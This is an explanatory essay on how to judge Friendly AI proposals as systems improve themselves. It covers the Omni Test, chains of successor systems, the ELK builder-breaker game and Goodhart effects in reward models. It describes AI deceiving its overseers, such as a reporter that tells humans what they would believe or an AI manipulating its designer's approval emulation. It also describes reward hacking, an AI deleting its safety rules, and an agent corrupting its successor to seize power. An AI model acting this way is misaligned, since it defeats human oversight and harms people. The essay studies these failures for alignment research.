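# Judging Friendly AI proposals by what they do as the system improves itself

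## What a Friendly AI proposal is and why self-improvement matters

Friendly AI is an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals and behaviour remain good for people however capable it becomes. The term dates from around 2001 and is the older name for much of what researchers now call AI alignment. A Friendly AI proposal is a plan for making such a system. It covers what goal the system will pursue, how it will acquire that goal, and who or what will check it afterwards. An assessor judges a proposal by asking what a system built to it would do. This is hard to answer because the system may change after it is built. An AI that can do research can help to redesign itself or build its replacement.

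A simple but complete proposal might cover an AI that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights. The programmers write software with the goal of keeping the total time drivers spend waiting as low as possible. An engineer reviews the timings each week and can flip a switch to restore the old fixed schedule.

Theorists often describe a goal like this as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent, meaning the system that acts, tries to make that number as high as it can. Here the number could be the negative of the day's total minutes of waiting, so a day with 40,000 minutes scores higher than a day with 50,000. The rule covers every outcome, including those its writer never thought of. A day on which nobody drives scores zero, the highest possible score. Today's large AI models learn their behaviour from data and contain no such rule in readable form, so for them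 the utility function is an idealisation.

### Good's argument and *Creating Friendly AI*

The argument about self-improvement is older than the term Friendly AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Later writers call much the same thing a superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the passage where Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

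The premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." They give a reason to think that each machine could improve on the last, but they don't establish how large the improvements would be or whether they would get harder to find. Commenters argued over this under *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American researcher who did most to develop the idea of Friendly AI. One objected that a program that learns to make its own loops more efficient becomes faster once and may then have nothing more to gain. Another replied that a program able to learn that trick could learn others, though the later ones might be harder to discover and worth less. Yudkowsky holds that the exact speed matters little, since a process that takes two years supports his argument as well as one that takes a week. For judging a proposal, that seems right up to a point, because a slow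 process can still end very far from where it began. But a slow process also gives people more time to notice trouble.

Yudkowsky had already made safety under self-improvement a design requirement in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length work for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system that advances past that point, "perhaps far beyond" it. A designer who accepts it cannot rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard works for a while and then fails completely. Yudkowsky also advised designers to assume that nobody can constrain the AI by force. In the traffic example, the engineer's switch breaks these rules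 if it works only because the system is too simple to find a way around it.

"Friendly" here describes conduct. Yudkowsky said it implied no particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. In his example, an AI that controls a city's traffic should do what is friendly for a traffic controller, and the same AI in charge of all the matter in a solar system should do what is friendly in that role. Its actions should also depend on the facts. He imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, each believing that its side causes fewer accidents. A friendly controller would direct cars to whichever side causes fewer, without having to be told the answer in advance.

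Yudkowsky admitted that this account did not yet say what friendly behaviour consists of. His quick summary, an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, was for human readers, who already know roughly what he means. By 2008 he was insisting that programmers should not write their personal values into the system at all, and pointed to his plan, coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what humanity would want on reflection.

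### Why a safe record does not settle the matter

Suppose the traffic-light system runs well for five years, so the city lets it write the software for its successor, which then writes the next version, and so on. By the eighth version, the system also sets road tolls, steers driverless cars and books repair crews. The five good years are evidence about the first version, which could only lengthen or shorten a green light. They provide very little evidence about how the eighth version will pursue a goal about waiting times when it has several new ways of reaching it, such as setting tolls so high that people give up their journeys. The final version is the one that has to be safe, and the city will have had no time to watch it at work when it arrives.

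In that story the AI's goal stays the same while its power to pursue it grows, but the goal may also change as the AI improves itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that an AI built without deep understanding would, by default, improve itself haphazardly. Each change would make it more capable overall, but some would also shift its values. Once it could guarantee the effects of its own modifications, it would keep whatever values it had by then. Yudkowsky wanted an AI guaranteed never to make a change that might alter its values, even over a billion modifications in a row, and he thought testing could not provide that guarantee.

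A billion is a rhetorical number, but the same point holds for much smaller ones. Suppose that each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shifting the goal, independently of the others. A tester who examines a single update will almost certainly find nothing wrong, but after a thousand updates the chance that the goal has never shifted is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This figure is not a forecast, because real updates are not independent and later checks may catch and reverse a shift. It does show how a process can pass nearly every inspection and still end with a different goal.

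A clean early record is some evidence for a proposal, because misbehavior in the early versions would be enough to reject it without projecting how later versions would behave. But a sound proposal and one whose fault appears only at greater power would both start with a clean record.

### What makes self-improvement recursive

Software that changes itself is common, but most of it is not what Good had in mind. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October 2026 survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, defines recursive self-improvement precisely enough to tell which systems qualify. In plain words, it is a process in which a system learns from experience, changes how it learns, and also changes the procedure that makes such changes, keeping the new procedure for later rounds.

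They write *h* for the system's current way of doing its tasks. *B* stands for the choices that steer its learning, such as which data to train on and what objective to train towards. *U* is the procedure that revises those choices. One round of improvement then looks like this:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The first line describes ordinary learning, in which the learning process *A* takes new experience *E* and, under the current choices *B*, produces a new way of doing the tasks. In the second line, the procedure *U* takes feedback *F* and produces new learning choices and a new version of itself. This second line is recursive because *U* appears on both sides of the equation.

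Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent, an AI that writes and repairs software, which keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent might add a standing instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. That changes *h*, how it works, but not how it learns. Or it might rewrite the rule that selects its training examples so that it trains on more corrected cases of missed tests, which changes *B*. In the recursive case, it revises the procedure for rewriting such rules. It used to adjust a rule directly from a count of failures, and now it searches through several candidate rules and tries them out. Every later round of learning then uses the new procedure. Most existing methods do not go this far. In standard machine learning, a human designer fixes the learning choices. Automated tools that pick algorithms and settings revise some of those choices,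 but they do so with a fixed search rule.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement differently. They require the learning loop to run without continuing human supervision and each round to build on the one before. A model that repeatedly writes its own training data under a fixed procedure would meet their definition, but it would fail the survey's test for recursive self-improvement because the procedure never changes. Pu and colleagues are less strict about human involvement, since they allow people to approve the changes. Their stricter requirement that the procedure itself change makes their definition more useful for assessing a proposal, because it identifies when earlier evidence may no longer apply. They warn that a safety check that was sound for updates from one procedure may no longer hold once the system has replaced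 that procedure.

### How much AI research AI systems do now

Using AI to speed up human research does not by itself make the process recursive, even when the speed-up is large. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes full recursive self-improvement from a future in which efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of the direction, and places itself on the human-directed path. Outsiders can't easily tell how far along that path it is because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one.

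Anthropic says Claude writes about 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, though some of his colleagues disagree. A broader measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads". Anthropic put that share at 26% in September 2026, Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

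An outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. Researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed the company's staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a figure of 1.9 on the company's own index of benchmarks. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's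 use of AI in its own research.

These numbers are uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

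Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, and Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has reached it.

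Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company judged that this model had not met it, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since the technical report covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. A sustained doubling is therefore likely but not certain, and the evidence for it covers one company over about a year.

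The threshold measures speed, not who is in charge. A laboratory could double its pace while people still make every important decision, and a system that rewrites its own learning procedure might gain very little from doing so. METR found that researchers at Anthropic use the models mainly as assistants, and that the models cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on their own. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that today's AI cannot build its own successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future.

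## Writing the proposal down and choosing how far to project it

To project a proposal is to work out what a system built to it would do at a higher level of capability than anyone has yet tested. The traffic-light proposal was complete only for a system that stays as it is. Once the city let the system write its own successor, nothing in the plan told the engineer what to do with the new software. An assessor needs five things in writing before starting:

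- The goal, stated precisely enough that two readers would rank the same outcomes in the same order.
- How the system acquires the goal. Programmers may write it into the code, or the system may learn it from training, in which case it may learn something slightly different.
- How successors come about: who or what designs a new version, and which tests it has to pass before it replaces the old one.
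- Who checks the running system, what they are able to see, and what they can do if they object.
- What the authors assume will never change.

The third item alone can reverse the result. Suppose the city accepts any new version that cuts total waiting time in a simulation. A version that sets tolls high enough to keep people at home would pass. The same version would fail if the city accepted only versions that control nothing but the lights. The goal is the same in both cases, so an assessor who knows only the goal can't tell which system the city will end up with.

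The fifth item is easy to leave out because an assumption that has always held is hard to notice. The traffic proposal relies on two such assumptions, that the software can reduce waiting only by changing the lights and that the engineer's switch will keep working.

One entry in *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 forum thread where people posted proposals for others to break, is a good example of a proposal too vague to project. The AI would obey temporary constraints called "Interim Friendliness" while it searched for a definition of true Friendliness. It would adopt the first definition that a "Proxy Judge" was very likely to approve. The author suggested that the judge might be a simulation of a research institute's board, of someone with a very high IQ or of a random healthy adult, or perhaps something more abstract with no simulation. He did not say what the interim constraints were.

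Commenters tried to project it anyway. One asked whether the AI just had to find an argument that would overpower one simulated human mind. Another suggested that the judge would forget to consider something. A third saw that neither objection could succeed because the author could read any unpleasant scenario and then rule it out by changing the constraints or the judge. "Please pick some specifics," the commenter wrote. The objections failed only because the entry made no definite prediction about what the AI would do.

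### Jumping to the limit

Once a proposal is specific, an assessor can go straight to the most extreme case, usually with the Omni Test from Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment. The assessor asks whether the design would stay safe if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. Nobody expects an AI to reach that state, but the test exposes designs that are safe only because the AI is ignorant or weak.

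Arbital supports the test with an analogy. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. The engineers would call this a major bug even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, since code that fails in one odd case must be handling some more general case wrongly. By the same reasoning, an AI that would do harm with unlimited power already has a fault, even if its present limits hide it.

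Arbital therefore counts it as a bug if the designers predict that the AI might act destructively given unlimited power. It also counts it as a bug if the AI searches for a way around a security measure, even if the designers strongly expect the search to fail, because they could have used that computing power for something else. The traffic-light system fails the first test because its goal scores empty roads highest, however they become empty.

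A design can pass without using unlimited power well, as long as it fails safely. Arbital compares two ways of handling a sudden gain in ability. In the first, programmers watch the AI and press a pause button if it becomes too capable. This fails the test because it works only if no gain is ever faster than their reactions. In the second, which passes, the AI detects that it has a new ability and pauses until a programmer approves its use. Arbital also favours lists of permitted plans over lists of forbidden ones, because a newly possible plan is then off limits until someone adds it. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are worth having as a second line of defence in case the design is wrong.

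One weakness of the NASA analogy is that the planets will line up eventually, but no AI will ever be omnipotent, so a design that fails only when the AI has impossible powers would never do any harm. Arbital answers that nobody can be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced AI's power, so a design shouldn't depend on a guess about it. This is persuasive when the guess is that an AI won't find a way past a filter, but much less so when the limit is a law of physics. Arbital itself relies on such laws for the second line of defence.

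Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty in the comments. He asked whether an AI made of many interacting subsystems must stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious to demand. He also doubted that it mattered much, because he expected the AI systems that design new AI systems to notice if massive gaps in power opened up between subsystems. One could reply that if a design fails at a large enough gap, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. Christiano did not find that compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

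Yudkowsky answered that the test does make this demand. If a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit A or shut down. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep the system safe otherwise. A third commenter pointed out that Christiano had said the gap was unlikely to arise, not that such a system was safe.

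Yudkowsky wanted a property of the design, while Christiano was offering a forecast. The two can be compatible in practice, because designers who know how large a gap is safe may be able to build the detector Yudkowsky asked for. If they don't know, the system's safety depends on the forecast, and the forecast belongs on the list of things the proposal assumes will never change.

### Going one generation at a time

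An assessor can instead begin with a system that people can check and follow its chain of successors. As in a mathematical induction, the assessor has to show that the first system is safe and that every safe system produces a safe successor. If both hold, every later version is safe, and nobody has to imagine the last one in detail. Some theorists have looked for a formal proof of the second claim.

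"Safe" must mean the same thing at every link, and it must include being good at making the next system. A traffic controller that has never caused an accident is safe in an ordinary sense, but it may still be careless when designing toll software.

The researcher Joshua Clymer defends this kind of projection in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. An AI passes Clymer's "god emperor test", which is close to the Omni Test, if it would still keep democratic institutions in charge when given absolute power. He points out that most humans would fail. A kind and seemingly ethical college friend of his said he would, given the chance, kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Clymer argues that the first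 AI in a chain doesn't need to pass, as long as each system can build a slightly more capable one that is at least as trustworthy.

In his example, developers train AI agents on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, where people can still check whether the agents followed instructions. The developers then ask these agents to build a system that will follow instructions on 24-month tasks, and that system builds one that people can trust with work in other fields. A weaker system can train a stronger one in at least two ways. Several 12-month agents can jointly grade a single 24-month agent. Or the agents can collect hard forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the answers, and grade the successor on questions they could not have answered themselves.

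At each step the new system faces tasks only a little different from those its makers have tested. An early agent might well be able to seize power by corrupting its successor, but it would have to disobey instructions on a task much like the ones in its training. Clymer thinks this is far less likely than misbehaviour by an AI that suddenly commands an army.

One commenter attacked the first link in the chain, arguing that people can tell a coding agent has cheated if it altered the tests, but have no comparable check on alignment research. Clymer replied that a slightly weaker AI would do the checking, and that an even weaker one would already have checked that AI. The checks lead back to the first system, which he accepts people have to get right. This is a smaller problem than the original one, since the first system need only be trustworthy on year-long research tasks.

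Yudkowsky doubts that even the smaller problem is within reach. Under another of Clymer's posts, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, the two discussed an AI that simulates Yudkowsky working for three months and builds a simulation of him working for six, and so on up to decades. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to simulate him would already be dangerous. He compared the plan to "IQ 60 people controlling IQ 80 people", who in turn control even smarter people. Clymer answered that the people at the start don't have to control the systems at the end, because each link in the chain only has to be right to trust the next.

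Another commenter objected to the step between links, arguing that several three-month workers cannot always replace one six-month worker, because some computations have to run in sequence, and safe parts do not always combine into a safe whole. Clymer conceded that his example was inefficient and said he expected later AI systems to find better methods. By the checklist above, that leaves a gap in the proposal, because an assessor can project only the first few links if the successors will use methods that nobody has described yet, and small risks at each link add up over a long chain.

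In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. This lets them test the plan as they go, and they conclude that it need not withstand arbitrarily capable AI, so they do not require it to pass the Omni Test. They acknowledge that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, it would very likely bring some major problem they had failed to foresee. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the assumption "scary as all hell" in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*.

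### What the debate on speed adds

In a series of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued partly about whether the steps will be small. The posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close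 to displacing anyone. Hanson attributed this to useful tools requiring thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, with the small ones usually coming from a big community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky's answer was what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs should gain more from early success than human teams with good tools.

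Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller when rivals share standards or information leaks between them. Yudkowsky first objected that a dominant AI could still be friendly. After Hanson reworded the post, Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on the list bears on how much, and how soon, people need to worry about friendliness.

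An assessor can use that list to choose a method. If progress comes from many small insights that leak between competitors, each generation will resemble the last and outsiders can compare it with its rivals, so following the chain makes sense. If one system can feed its gains back into itself, it may go through many generations between two inspections, so the limit is the more useful guide. DeepMind's assumption covers only the size of the steps, and a process that moves in small steps can still be fast. Following the chain also requires enough time to check each version before it builds the next.

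### The Friendly AI Game

Both ways of projecting need someone to think of ways a proposal could fail. *The Friendly AI Game* began when someone at a London meeting suggested an AI that cares only about a small geographical area, and someone else replied that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. In the game, one player posts a utility function, stated as precisely as possible, and others explain how a superhuman AI with that function would bring about something hideous. *The Friendly AI Game* suggests that this would be fun, might convince people that the problem is hard, and could even turn up a good proposal.

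One player, Alexandros, entered the rule "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of". The AI would contain an emulation of its designer, a working software copy of their mind, and would submit every plan to it before acting. Alexandros thought this would block the obvious tricks, because the designer would not approve a plan to write deceptively complicated plans or to alter the designer's own judgement.

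The first serious objection was that the AI would need approval even to ask for approval, so it could never do anything. If it had some exemptions, it would find a way to use them to modify the designer. Another player suggested making "ask for approval" the only action that needs no approval. That stops the regress, but the AI may then come across a plan containing a sequence of words that makes the designer approve almost anything. A defender replied that this could happen only by accident, because the designer would never approve a deliberate search for such words. But the AI does a great deal of computing before it has a plan to submit. The regress returns if the designer has to approve each step of that computing, and otherwise the AI might search for such words unobserved. Alexandros proposed the same exemption again and said he wasn't sure it solved the problem.

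Another objection applies even if the AI isn't trying to trick anyone. Suppose it wants to make ten thousand tiny changes to the world, each harmless on its own but catastrophic in some combination. No human can read the full list of consequences, so the AI has to summarise it, and an AI that knows which details matter morally would not need a supervisor. One reply compares the AI to a waitress who mentions that the ice cream contains peanuts. She doesn't know whether the customer is allergic, but she knows enough to ask. This is a fair reply for a single ingredient, but it doesn't help much with ten thousand changes, because there are far too many combinations to ask about.

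Each repair moved the difficulty, first from the goal to the request for approval, then to the computing behind the request, and finally to the summary. Designers can use this to see which component needs work. But the game has no rule for deciding who has won. Players offered jokes alongside serious failures, and one said he was writing amusing science fiction, not serious arguments.

### Building and breaking

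*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes Christiano's stricter method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose video looks best. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the AI must in some sense know this to predict the video. The builder's task is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about what the AI knows.

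A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, people train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it will also be honest about harder ones.
2. The breaker describes a case in which this might fail. The AI and the people reason about the vault with different internal models of the world.
3. The builder says what the training ought to produce in that case, which is a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms.
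4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.
5. The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible.

The breaker wins this round because both reporters give the same answers on every simple scene, so the training data don't favor the honest one. The builder then proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the results truthfully. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human understanding. It would catch every human trick but miss tampering that exploits physics no human knows. Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people more science. The breaker answers that ordinary training may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than science can, so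 catching up with the AI might take people more resources than is practical.

The breaker's story can be unlikely, but it must be possible and specific. In it, the reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, when the AI knows better. Players may leave out details they could supply on request, as a mathematician leaves routine steps out of a proof. The Interim Friendliness entry would have failed in the first round because its author would have had to choose a judge.

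Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard because a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. They also expect to work faster by studying simple imaginary cases than by waiting for experiments. A defeat in this game shows that the strategy doesn't rule the failure out, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in practice, because a real AI might still learn the honest reporter. They think a strategy that survives is ready for testing.

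### Which projection to use

An assessor can apply both projections to the same proposal. The table gives the cases where one is more informative.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal states its goal explicitly | Jump to the limit | The assessor can look for the highest-scoring outcome directly |
| Safety depends on something the AI cannot know or do | Jump to the limit | The Omni Test removes that limit and shows what depended on it |
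| Capability may jump, or grow faster than people can check it | Jump to the limit | There may be no intermediate version to examine |
| The system learns its goal from training | One generation at a time | Nobody can read off what it would do with unlimited power, but people can test the next version |
| Each version differs little from the last, and someone checks it before it builds another | One generation at a time | Evidence about one version still bears on the next |
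| The proposal leaves later safety work to the AI | One generation at a time | The result depends on whether each system can make a trustworthy successor |

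## Projecting a written goal pursued with more power

When a proposal states its goal in writing, an assessor can take the goal exactly as written, work out which outcome would score highest if the system could use any means at all, and compare that outcome with what the authors wanted. Suppose the city repairs its traffic-light goal, which scored empty roads highest, by requiring at least 100,000 car journeys a day. The top score now goes to a day on which 100,000 driverless cars each circle an empty car park once. This outcome meets the goal as written, but nobody at the city wanted it.

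The middle step is the hard one, because people tend to picture the outcome the goal's author intended. It helps to take each quantity the goal measures and look for the easiest way to change it, including by altering the people concerned or the measuring instrument.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply this procedure to several moral theories. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie who will return in fifty years. The reader must then give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its orders literally.

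The genie's "superpower" lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expects. Its "literalness" means it acts only on precise rules and doesn't fill the gaps with common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a self-improving AI with a fixed goal would have both properties, and they work out what it might do with each theory.

Under hedonistic utilitarianism, people should produce as much pleasure as possible. A programmer who gives an AI this goal has to define pleasure, and one definition from neuroscience is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. The AI could then use drugs or surgery to attach the maximum gloss to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. A broader definition might count any reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. Human beings need far more resources than it takes to produce such a signal, so the AI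 could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal at the maximum.

An AI that minimises human suffering would find a painless way to kill everyone, since a world without humans contains no human suffering. The traffic-light system ends up with empty roads by the same reasoning.

**Desire satisfaction.** No world can satisfy everyone's desires, because one person's desires often contradict each other and different people's desires conflict. So although this goal looks safer than pleasure, since people want many other things too, the AI could get a higher score by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

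Fixed rules can conflict or fail to cover a case, and sometimes every available action harms someone. If the programmers add the rules outside the AI's goal, the rules are obstacles to that goal, and the AI could delete the code that contains them or build a new machine without them. If the programmers write the rules into the goal, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human". Defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the same problem as defining pleasure.

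A committed hedonist could reply that a universe of tiny ecstatic minds is the best one. The procedure can't refute this, because it only compares the outcome with what the people who wrote the goal wanted. But hedonists can use it to see what they are asking for, which most people don't want.

The desire-satisfaction case depends on how the goal is worded, because rewiring people raises the score only if the goal counts the desires they have afterwards. A goal that counted only their present desires would not reward rewiring, although conflicts between those desires would still have to be resolved. The rules case also assumes a particular design, in which restrictions are added to a powerful goal-seeker.

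Muehlhauser and Helm present the cases as aids to intuition and say they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do. They also admit they haven't shown that every moral theory fails. They leave many untested, including contract theories and virtue ethics, and they favour a goal based on what people would want if they knew more. The cases are still a good argument against any goal that names one valued thing and assumes the rest will follow.

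### Selecting on an imperfect measure

Each of these goals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An assessor can't use the law alone to predict how much value will be lost by pursuing a proxy, because that depends on how the proxy fails.

Suppose the city runs thousands of possible timing plans through a simulation and picks the one with the highest score. Each plan's score *p* is its true value *v* plus an error *e* that the simulation makes. If value and error are independent, both follow the normal bell curve and both average zero, then the expected value of a plan with score *p* is:

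E[v | p] = p × var(v) / (var(v) + var(e))

Here var means variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between plans. If the errors vary as much as the values do, a plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. If the variance of the errors is three times that of the values, the same plan is worth 1.5 on average. The winning plan is therefore usually worth less than its score, but a higher score still means a better plan on average, and the city never loses by choosing more strictly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general version of this formula that allows for averages other than zero.

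Extreme errors are very rare under a bell curve, but errors can also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous. Suppose a rare bug in the simulation makes a plan appear to save a million hours. The top-scoring plan will be one that triggers the bug, and it may be no better than a plan picked at random.

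Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the city accepts only plans that score at least *t*, and *t* rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, and the value is independent of the error and has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of an accepted plan falls back to the average for all plans. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

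Their main concern was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, hoping to stay where the reward model is reliable.

The penalty for changing the language model can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If one reply in a million mistakenly gets a reward of ten million, it adds 10 to the average reward. The other 999,999 replies can stay the same, so the model hardly changes and there is almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that such solutions exist, but that doesn't mean training would find them.

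Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. A search for strings with extreme scores found no enormous rewards. These reward models therefore seem to avoid the catastrophic problem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that later ones may have heavier tails and that errors in practice are probably not independent of value. A designer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap doesn't make the reward accurate, and a system can still reach it in a way nobody wanted.

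### Leaving out something people value

The error in these formulas is random, whereas the Golem Genie's goals fail because they leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose goal includes only some of the things a person values. One example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise the sum of the other two.

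The following figures fit that model, with a starting point chosen for illustration:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better, because revenue and engagement are low and raising them is worth losing a little diversity. It keeps going after further gains stop being worth the loss, because its goal doesn't include diversity. A designer who checked the system before that point would see both the proxy and the true value rising.

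The damage in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the result can be arbitrarily bad, meaning worse than any level one cares to name. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- The goal omits at least one thing the person values, and nobody changes the goal later.
- The system pushes the proxy score as high as it can go.
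- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted thing can fall far enough. The worse the result in question, the lower it must be able to fall.

The third condition often holds because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue matters less, while the amount of other things given up for it stays the same or grows. When all four conditions hold, the method the system uses makes no difference.

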